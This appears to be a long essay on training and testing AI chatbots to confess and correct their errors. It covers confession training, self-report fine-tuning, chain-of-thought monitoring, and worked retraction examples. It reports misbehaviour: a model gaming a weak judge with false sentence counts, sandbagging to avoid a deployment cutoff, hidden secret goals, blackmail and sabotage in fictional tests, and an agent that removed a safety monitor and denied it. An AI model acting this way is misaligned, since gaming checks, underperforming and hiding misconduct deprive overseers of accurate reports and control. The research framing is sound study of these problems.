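Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly where, so the judge only has to check that spot. OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts with exact sentence lengths, such as a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these violations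 in the answers. The confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, and eventually the model admitted nearly every violation.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tested it on tasks that were unlike its training and designed to provoke scheming, cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

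### What confessions miss

Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring because it suggests that the model rarely hid mistakes deliberately, but it limits how much confessions can help with ordinary public errors. When Grok said that a photograph from Gaza was taken in Yemen, it may well have had no internal sign that anything was wrong. If so, it would have reported its answer as correct even in an honest confession.

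Barak and colleagues examined a newer training run more closely, sorting confessions by whether the model tied its bad behaviour to a failed requirement, mentioned it elsewhere, was unsure, left it out or denied it. After training, when the model had behaved badly, it was more likely to state plainly that it had failed a requirement, where before it had often been unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already rarely accused itself falsely.

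In one test, by contrast, fewer confessions counted as complete after training. The test measured sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, and the model was warned that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of the incomplete confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. This motive is also the part of the confession that an outsider would find hardest to check.

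It is still unclear whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in those earlier confessions either. There may have been little lying to remove, in which case the improvement came from a more thorough search for faults. A better test would start with a model that lies when asked to confess. Researchers at Anthropic worked with models trained to lie, and found that adding a section reserved for honest answers worked no better than training the model's ordinary replies to be honest.

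A developer can also look for misconduct by reading the model's chain of thought, which Barak and colleagues regard as complementary to confessions. A chain of thought can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession has a fixed structure and may cover only the questions it poses. In many of the researchers' comparisons, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, an advantage that has become more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

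The main drawback for someone challenging a chatbot in public is that the confession goes to whoever can send the system message. The user gets the ordinary reply, which is still trained using all the usual scores. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour, not to prevent it. An operator could request a confession whenever a user disputes an answer and withhold any reply that contradicts the confession, but that would be a new use of the method.

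### Practice at owning up

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained the ordinary reply instead. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, used only 770 short conversations, made by pairing each of 385 school-level questions with a right and a wrong answer. In each conversation, the assistant gave one of the answers, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the training included giving false answers as well as admitting them.

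The researchers then gave the model longer tasks in which the system prompt set a secret goal and ordered strict confidentiality. In one, the model planned a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location with an outside address. In another, it tutored a student and tried to get the student's email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, while the retrained version nearly always admitted it. In control runs with no secret goal, the retrained version claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. On a score that combines missed and false admissions, where 1 is perfect, the retrained version got 0.98 and the original got 0. The retrained version also disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goals, depending on the task.

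The retrained model disclosed most when the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question and became more open later. It denied or refused more often without that first question and with more open wording. Models tend to agree with what they have already written, which makes them defend false answers but can therefore also keep them from retracting an admission. Questions about whether the model had done harm worked least well, partly because some of the goals, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

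A model that learns to admit a wrong date does not necessarily become honest in general. The system prompt had ordered secrecy, so any training that made the model less obedient to system prompts would also have produced more admissions. After the retraining, when a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. The secret goals were also written in the prompt, where the model could read them, whereas a model may be unable to describe a habit it picked up in training. Anthropic has worked on that problem with Introspection Adapters, published in April 2026, which train models to report behaviour they learned in fine-tuning.

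Li and colleagues also tested which part of the training mattered. When they trained only the admissions and not the false answers, the model revealed no details of its goals on any task. In another test, they used questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Training it to call that answer false, which was correct, mostly removed the benefit. Training it to call the answer true, which matched its own belief, restored much of the benefit. The method apparently teaches a model to report what it believes, so, like confession training, it can't help much with mistakes the model doesn't recognize.

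Practice at giving false answers can make a model less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model trained with the original recipe got 43% of simple factual questions wrong, even though GPT-4.1 could answer them. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three much harder tests, so the harm may be mostly limited to questions that resemble the training examples.

One remedy is to train the model to admit only mistakes it really makes, which Chaurasia and colleagues tried in 2026. Their model had an error rate of 11%, close to that of the untrained model, against 48% for their own version of the original method, but most of the honesty disappeared too. In one test, they presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own and asked whether it was truthful. The score was the rate of admissions for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Without pressure, every version did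 well, including the untrained one. When the system prompt told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the version trained on invented errors scored 48 points, while the version trained on its own errors scored 5, no better than the untrained model.

They could not explain the gap. One possibility was that the model believed its own mistakes, so training it to disown them taught it nothing about honesty. But training it to disown mistakes it held strongly gave almost the same result as training it to disown mistakes it made only occasionally. All of this work used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and mostly relied on a single training run of each kind.

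A chatbot that gets four in ten familiar facts wrong is no use to the public, even if it readily admits its errors. One solution is to separate the honest reporter from the model that does the work. Li and colleagues had their retrained model answer questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. It still beat the original by a wide margin, but a prepared cover story now threw it off on all four tasks, instead of just one as before. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software leaves switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot make those answers worse. An operator would still have to decide when the reporter should answer the public.

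### Changing course during an answer and after feedback

A model can also correct itself before anyone complains. Two methods from 2024 introduced the basic ideas. In one, researchers taught models to write a reset signal when a reply was turning unsafe and then start afresh, with the software showing the user only the new attempt. In the other, researchers at Google DeepMind let a model answer twice and scored the second attempt by

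c₂ + α × (c₂ − c₁),

where c₁ and c₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of a bonus for improving. Fixing an error earns 1 + α, repeating a right answer earns 1, and abandoning a right answer costs α. Without the bonus, a model can do well by giving its best answer first and hardly touching it afterwards, so it gets no practice at correction.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) suggests why models have to be taught to correct their errors. It examines how closely models follow their earlier reasoning when a new message arrives. GPT-4o rated how strongly each reply relied on the previous one, and the ratings were statistically indistinguishable whether the earlier reasoning was sound or misleading. Most failures in long conversations could be traced to a model's own previous replies. These results fit what Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma's visible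 answers. The paper proposes reinforcement learning with "single-turn anchors", which trains the model to match its performance when it gets the whole task in one message.

*MulFeRL* (2026) trains models to revise their answers in response to verbal criticism. In its tests, the feedback points out errors and suggests how to repair them but must not reveal the right answer. The model then tries again, and the researchers measure accuracy after every revision. Because the model can't copy the right answer from the feedback, the test measures whether it can use the criticism.

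That is close to a good public challenge, such as asking a chatbot to spell "seventeen" and count again. But public critics are often wrong. A model trained only on sound criticism could learn that critics are always right, and would then give up correct answers to anyone who objected confidently. The training therefore also needs mistaken criticism, with a penalty for giving in to it. The 2024 formula has such a penalty, subtracting α when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

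### Examples or reasons

Developers can also train a model on written examples of good conduct, but it may learn little beyond those examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using a different kind of misconduct. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it took such action in 22% of tests.

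Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on a different set, in which the assistant did the same things but also explained its ethical reasoning, lowered it to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%. The pattern was similar when every set had the same number of examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

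The most efficient training used conversations very different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test and included reasons, and the model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Skipping the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution raised the rate of misconduct to 19%, hardly better than no training.

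If corrections work the same way, thousands of examples in which an assistant apologises and gives the right date may teach a model little more than the form of a correction. It might learn more from explaining why evidence did or did not justify a retraction, or from advising someone who had published a mistake. This is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and sabotage, not retraction. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could likewise describe well how a good assistant takes criticism and still not behave that way itself.

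Lindsey was less optimistic in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw training on test-like cases fail to carry over, and whose successes came from smaller models and a few kinds of dilemma. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it covers later models and more kinds of training. It is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect from new training examples, though the experiments are more helpful for choosing which examples to try first.

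### A test for graceful correction

A developer who has trained a model to correct itself therefore needs to test it in situations unlike the training. The test could start with questions that have known answers, using equal numbers of the model's right and wrong responses. The responses should be the model's own because models respond differently to text that someone else has inserted. The developer would then challenge every response and vary the following:

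| What varies | Versions | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation | True or false | The model confesses to anything |
| The wording | Mild or hostile | The model responds to tone |
| The evidence | None, a pointer to the error, or an invented source | The model ignores good evidence or accepts any |
| The session | The same chat, or a new one that quotes the answer | The model corrects itself only in one of the two |
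| The operator's instructions | Neutral, or an order to defend earlier answers | The model conceals errors under orders |

Tests of whether a model admits its errors need to include false accusations, because a model that confesses too readily will look honest if every accusation is true. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often models confessed to traits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to making up citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so on 1 of 40 each.

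Apology and content need separate scores. Coders can answer yes or no to whether a reply apologises. Content is harder to score, as the coders' disagreements in the study by Alnasser and colleagues showed. It would help to show coders only the reply, ask them to answer the original question from it, and compare their answer with the correct one. A reply that leaves them unable to answer would count as a failure.

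Suppose a model accused of error withdraws 90% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones, and apologises 95% of the time whether or not the accusation is true. A second model withdraws 75% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and apologises for 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The first model scores higher on both measures if only true accusations count. Subtracting each model's rates for false accusations from its rates for true ones gives the first model 10 points for withdrawals and 0 for apologies, and the second 70 and 50.

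Such a test need not be very large. Researchers need about 290 challenges in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of wrong answers withdrawn, at the usual significance level. Combining true or false accusations, mild or hostile wording, and the two kinds of session gives eight conditions, or about 2,300 challenges in total. Each further variable combined with these at least doubles that total.

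Some accusations should concern a conversation that the model can't see. It would be wrong to either confess or deny the error in these cases, so they need a separate score for whether the reply says that the model can't see the conversation and corrects the claim on the assumption that the quotation is accurate. Researchers should also repeat the original questions in fresh sessions, as Lyu and colleagues did, and include errors that nobody challenged for comparison. If the challenged errors recur as often as the others, replies that promised improvement should lose marks.

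Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for any of this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own conduct with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. When they were asked which of two situations would make them behave more harmfully, the correlation rose to 0.22. Much of that may reflect what models know about AI assistants in general, since questions about a generic assistant reached 0.16.

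The developer should keep the test questions, and anything closely resembling them, out of training. Otherwise the model could score well and still have problems in other situations.

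## What an honest public reply should contain

A developer has to decide what a good reply looks like before scoring a model's replies to challenges. Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and parts of both documents apply directly to this question.

### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would. They don't think this requires "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". One reason they give is that fear distorts judgement, so people who are anxious about failing often behave worse than people who feel secure enough to respond to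 reasons. They hope the same security will let Claude push back when something seems off.

The passage describes Claude's attitude toward its mistakes but doesn't say what Claude should write to someone a mistake has hurt. The hope that Claude will learn from a mistake also fits training better than a single conversation, which doesn't change the model's weights. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to face evidence of its flaws without concluding that its commitments to safety and ethics are "flimsy or unreal". That matters if a model's earlier output acts as evidence about which character it is playing, because a model that treats an insult it wrote as proof of its true nature may then be more likely to write another.

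They also warn that a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. A rule to apologise whenever someone complains could have the same effect.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.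 A public correction needs both, because the person harmed by a false post is often not the person complaining about it.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new guidance, models should make errors and risks visible and should not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless they know that they have. A model without a memory tool therefore shouldn't write "I've noted this for next time". Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that a model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

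An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October 2025, told the model not to mislead users, developers or third parties. It classed deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying. An apology that avoids saying whether the original claim still stands could break that rule. Under pressure, the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". Much of this has probably survived in some form, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

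Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown. Both approaches should lead to the same correction in an ordinary dispute about a date, but they might differ when an operator doesn't want a correction. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, honesty was a default that explicit instructions could override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure. An operator could presumably have likewise told a chatbot not to discuss its mistakes. OpenAI noted that misleading people with a model's output might break its usage policies, but someone reading the reply would have no sign that an operator had interfered.

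Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI wrote that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin points out that only a week earlier, OpenAI had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### How people receive a correction

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people recruited online to choose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot. Participants saw a fictional user, Alice, catch the chatbot in three kinds of mistake. It suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked problem solving and teamwork, cited an article that didn't exist, and apparently gave the wrong time for a reservation. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on regret and the harm to Alice, and an explanatory one told her how the mistake happened. The chatbot then fixed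 the mistake in the same way after each apology.

People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but for the biased career advice they favoured the empathic one because it acknowledged the emotional impact. They didn't clearly prefer any apology for the invented article, although they considered it a serious mistake.

The researchers wrote the explanations, so participants had no reason to ask whether they were true. In the explanatory apology for the career advice, the chatbot attributed the advice to stereotypes and biases "present in my training set". That is plausible, but a deployed model can't normally confirm it for a particular answer. A developer who trained a model on these preferences would be rewarding it for naming causes, which it usually has the least information about. Participants also always chose between two apologies, so the study doesn't show how people would receive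 a correction without an apology.

Ashktorab and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents restored trust better by blaming themselves for a mistake, while machine-like agents did better by blaming their surroundings. The explanation that best restores trust therefore depends partly on how humanlike the agent seems, which is not evidence of why it failed.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Peter Kim and colleagues, 2004) found a similar risk in two experiments on how people respond to apologies and denials. Participants assessed an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. The accusation was either that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules, a failure of competence, or that the error was deliberate, a failure of integrity. Apologising restored trust better than denial when the accusation concerned competence,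 but denial worked better when it concerned integrity. A common explanation is that people accept that anyone can make a mistake but take a single dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest character. If evidence of guilt emerged later, however, applicants who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

Giving the wrong year for a battle looks like a failure of competence, while claiming to have run a program that never ran looks more like a failure of integrity. If people judge chatbots as they judge job applicants, which they may not, a developer who trains a model only to gain trust could teach it to deny failures of integrity, where readers most need the truth. The risk that evidence will later expose a denial would discourage this only where outsiders can see the evidence. Public posts leave a trace, but the logs of an agent's actions are often private.

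*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested what readers believed after reading a reply, rather than which reply they liked. 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's reply to a student who had asked for study resources about each one, and then rated the statements again. Some replies refuted the statement explicitly, some objected only through indirect wording such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", some agreed first and then objected indirectly, and some only agreed.

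For the English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably reduced belief in the false statements. Even after a refutation, they judged the statement inaccurate in fewer than half of their final ratings (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German). After indirect objections alone, the figure was about 29% in both languages. Among the Chinese speakers, only the replies that agreed first and then objected indirectly had a significant effect. Each group was small, with 300 people divided among three languages and four kinds of reply, so I would not conclude much from that difference.

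The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the objection. The wording in the experiment was also typical of what models write. Across seven models and five languages, 65.3% of replies to requests like the student's objected to the false statement in some way, and 29.4% both objected and agreed, usually agreeing first.

These readers saw a model correct a student's false statement, whereas a retraction corrects the model's own. But in both cases readers have to work out which claim is correct, so vague wording seems likely to cause similar trouble. A reply that thanks the challenger for raising an important point about a complicated case may please everyone without making clear that the claim was false.

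### Working out the reply

Newspapers have long admitted errors to readers who didn't complain about them. A typical correction reads, "An earlier version of this article gave the wrong year for the treaty. It was 1951." It identifies the error, gives the right fact and appears with the article, where later readers will find it. Editors rarely add how bad they feel, and they normally check a complaint before printing a correction.

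A chatbot can follow most of this example, in the following order.

1. Check what the output said. Read the original post and not just the challenger's account of it, and search for it if it isn't in the context window.
2. Judge the charge on its merits. Look for evidence that doesn't come from the earlier answer or from the people arguing about it. The number of complaints and their tone are poor substitutes.
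3. Identify the error and who may be hurt by it. That may be someone outside the conversation, or a reader about to act on bad advice.
4. Retract and correct it plainly. Put the correct fact in the first sentence or two, and withdraw only what was wrong.
5. Limit claims about causes and promises to what the available records support.
6. Point to whoever can act, such as an operator who can remove a post or pay a refund.

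If the output was dangerous, the reply should give safety instructions before explaining the error. For example, it should first tell someone who may already have mixed two cleaning products to get into fresh air.

The reply should not reproduce the harmful material. If a chatbot used a slur, "I used a racist insult" identifies the output well enough. A false claim is harder to handle, because readers need to know which claim the chatbot is withdrawing. Some misinformation researchers have argued that repeating a falsehood can reinforce it even in a correction, though *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that results vary between contexts. A sensible compromise is to lead with the truth and mention the false claim once, without its colourful details.

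Self-abasement doesn't help either. It takes up space that the correction needs, and turns the reader's attention from the person harmed to the chatbot.

Unlike a newspaper editor, who can change the original article, a chatbot that replies in a thread often can't edit its earlier post or reach the people who saw it. If 40,000 people saw a screenshot of a false answer and 20 saw the correction, at most one reader in 2,000 learned of the mistake. The operator may be the only one who can attach the correction to the original. An agent that can edit its own posts should correct the original and note what it changed, so that nobody mistakes the new version for the old one.

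### A false report of a conviction

Suppose a chatbot posts in a public thread that a court convicted Ines Varrand, town treasurer of Eastmere, of fraud in 2024. (Varrand and Eastmere are invented.) In fact the court convicted her former deputy, and Varrand testified for the prosecution. A reader objects and links to the judgment, which the chatbot can open.

A defensive reply might read:

> My answer drew on reliable public sources. Ines Varrand's involvement in the Eastmere fraud case is well documented, and readers can draw their own conclusions.

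This reply doubles down on a claim that the judgment contradicts. Varrand was involved in the case as a witness, so each part of the second sentence is defensible, but the whole sentence suggests that she was guilty. Someone who checked only whether the reply's statements were literally true might approve it.

An empty apology could look like this:

> You're right to raise this, and I'm sorry for any confusion. Court cases can be complicated, so it's a good idea to check official sources.

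The tone is better, but a reader who sees only this reply still can't tell whether Varrand has a conviction. The words "any confusion" also suggest that readers misunderstood a sound answer, when the answer was clear but false. The advice to check official sources is particularly weak because the challenger has just supplied one.

A self-abasing reply goes wrong differently:

> I am deeply ashamed. I destroyed an innocent woman's life by calling her a fraudster and a thief who robbed her own town. I am a broken system that nobody should trust, and I will never let this happen again.

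A reader could work out from this reply that the accusation was false. But the chatbot had not previously called Varrand a thief who robbed her town, so the reply adds a new accusation, which a cropped screenshot would spread. The chatbot also doesn't know whether her life is destroyed, and it can't keep its promise. Telling people to trust nothing it writes undermines the correction, which they need to believe.

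A good reply is plainer:

> The court convicted Ines Varrand's former deputy of fraud, not Varrand. I was wrong to say it had convicted Varrand, and I withdraw that. The judgment linked above shows that she was a prosecution witness. I'm sorry I falsely accused her of a serious crime. I may have confused two people in the same case, but I can't confirm that. I can't remove the post, but the company that runs this account can. You can report the post through the company's help page.

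The first two sentences would still work as a correction if someone cropped the rest. The chatbot gives a possible cause but marks it as a guess, and it makes no promise about future sessions. It also doesn't say that Varrand has never been convicted of anything, because the judgment establishes only what happened in one case, and a chatbot that has just overstated the evidence against someone shouldn't then overstate the evidence in their favor.

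The apology is the most debatable part of the reply. Since some doubt that an AI can apologise, one could cut "and I'm sorry" without weakening the correction. Keeping it is a courtesy that recognises the accusation was serious. It isn't an apology from the company, which would still have to decide whether to contact Varrand.

### When the charge is false, or the post is out of sight

Now suppose that the court did convict Varrand, and her supporters call the post a lie. The chatbot opens the judgment and looks for an appeal. It could then write:

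> The court convicted Ines Varrand of fraud on 4 March 2024, and here is its judgment. I checked for an appeal and found none, so I stand by the post. If you know of a later ruling, could you link to it?

The chatbot has nothing to apologise for here, and an apology would suggest to readers that the conviction was in doubt. It also doesn't begin by calling the objection understandable or partly valid, since readers may then miss that it is defending its answer. By asking for a later ruling, the chatbot tells the supporters what would change its answer, since repeating the complaint would not.

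If prosecutors charged Varrand but the case never reached a verdict, the chatbot should withdraw the word "convicted" and keep the charge, with its source. If a higher court has since overturned the conviction, the chatbot should begin its correction with that fact. If it can find no record either way, it should say that it has no source for the accusation and is withdrawing it, without claiming to know that the accusation is false. Accusing a named person of a crime requires evidence, so the lack of it is reason enough to retract.

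In another version, the court convicted the deputy, and a reader in a new thread complains that the chatbot accused Varrand "yesterday". The reader gives no link, and a search doesn't find the post. The chatbot could reply:

> I can't see that post, so I can't confirm what it said. If it said that a court convicted Ines Varrand of fraud, it was wrong. The court convicted her former deputy, and here is the judgment. A link to the post would help the company that runs this account find and correct it.

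People rightly distrust apologies with an "if" in them, such as "I'm sorry if anyone was offended". The speaker knows what happened and uses the "if" to cast doubt on the harm. In the chatbot's reply, the "if" applies to the one fact it can't establish, what the post said, and the correction about Varrand is unconditional.

Without a record of the post, the AI would be guessing whether it confessed or denied writing it. A careful model would be unlikely to make such an accusation, but that isn't enough to justify a denial. A screenshot would help, but people can forge screenshots, so the operator should check its own logs before treating one as proof.

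Answering at all is also risky, because someone who wants Varrand's name next to the word "fraud" could invent the post and ask the chatbot to correct it. If a search finds nobody making the accusation, the chatbot can ask for a link before writing anything about a court case. This would delay the reply to an honest complaint, but the delay seems acceptable when nobody else appears to have seen the claim.

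### Could an admission be used in court?

A company's lawyers may dislike the good reply because it is a public admission that the chatbot made a false accusation, and Varrand could quote it if she sued for defamation. They might prefer the chatbot to say nothing, or to be as vague as the empty apology.

The worry has some basis, but the admission adds less risk than it seems to. Varrand would already have the post and the judgment, which together show that the accusation was false. Leaving the post uncorrected after a clear complaint could do the company more harm, because more people would read it and the company could no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know. A more guarded apology would not have helped Air Canada against Jake Moffatt, who won because the airline had been careless.

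Some laws also protect people who apologise. In British Columbia, where Moffatt brought his claim, a 2006 law prevents courts from treating an apology as evidence of fault, even if it admits fault. Many American states protect only expressions of sympathy, often just in medical cases or after accidents. Many also limit the defamation damages a publisher owes if it promptly corrects the statement, though some of these laws cover only traditional media. Legislators didn't write these laws with chatbots in mind, so a company would be unwise to rely on them.

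The lawyers have a good case for limiting what the chatbot says about the law. It should say that its statement was false, but not whether it "defamed" Varrand or whether the company was "negligent". The chatbot is in no position to reach those legal conclusions, and readers don't need them to understand the correction.

An operator that still won't allow admissions would do less damage by telling the chatbot to decline to comment and refer people to the company than by telling it to defend the post. In 2025, OpenAI ranked refusing to answer above lying by omission, and both above an outright lie, for models that have to protect confidential instructions. The same ranking makes sense here. A refusal is bad for Varrand because it leaves the false accusation standing, but it doesn't give readers a second reason to believe the accusation.

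### Could a crowd force a false retraction?

A firm commitment to retracting errors could also attract people who want true statements removed. If Varrand really had been convicted, her supporters might flood the thread with complaints until the chatbot withdrew its statement, then share the retraction as proof of her innocence.

Whether this works depends on what triggers a retraction. In the earlier invented figures, people object to wrong answers five times as often as to right ones, so one objection raises the chance of an error from 4% to 17%. A second and third objection would raise it to 51% and then 84% if they were independent. A chatbot that treated every complaint as independent would give in to three people. But three supporters repeating one another provide little more evidence than one of them, so the chance should stay close to 17%.

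A 17% chance of error is still high for an accusation of fraud. If leaving a false accusation up is nine times as bad as withdrawing a true one, the chatbot should withdraw the claim whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%. If it couldn't check the claim, it would have to retract after a single complaint. Checking first can avoid this. Suppose the chatbot would find a matching court judgment in 95% of cases where the conviction was real and in 1% of cases where it wasn't. Finding one would reduce the chance of an error from 17% to about 0.2%, and further complaints from the supporters wouldn't change the answer. The chatbot should therefore always check after a serious complaint, but retract only in some cases.

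The supporters could respond with evidence of their own, such as a forged ruling or a set of web pages that quote one another. The chatbot should prefer the court's records to anything that first appeared during the dispute, and treat pages that copy one another as a single source.

Persistence is harder to defend against. Suppose the chatbot wrongly gives way in only 2% of conversations, and the supporters try 200 times in separate sessions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

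1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%.

They only need to share that one. No realistic amount of training would make failures rare enough to rule this out, and each new session would start without any information from the others.

Newspapers deal with a similar problem by keeping their corrections in one place. An operator could publish a dated record of disputed answers, showing what the chatbot posted, what a person found when they checked it, and whether the answer stands. In each new session, the chatbot could read the record before replying and link to the relevant entry. Someone who saw a screenshot of a retraction could look for the entry, and be suspicious if the record still listed the conviction as correct. The record would need the same protection as any other correction, because a crowd that could edit it could change the chatbot's answers without having to persuade it.
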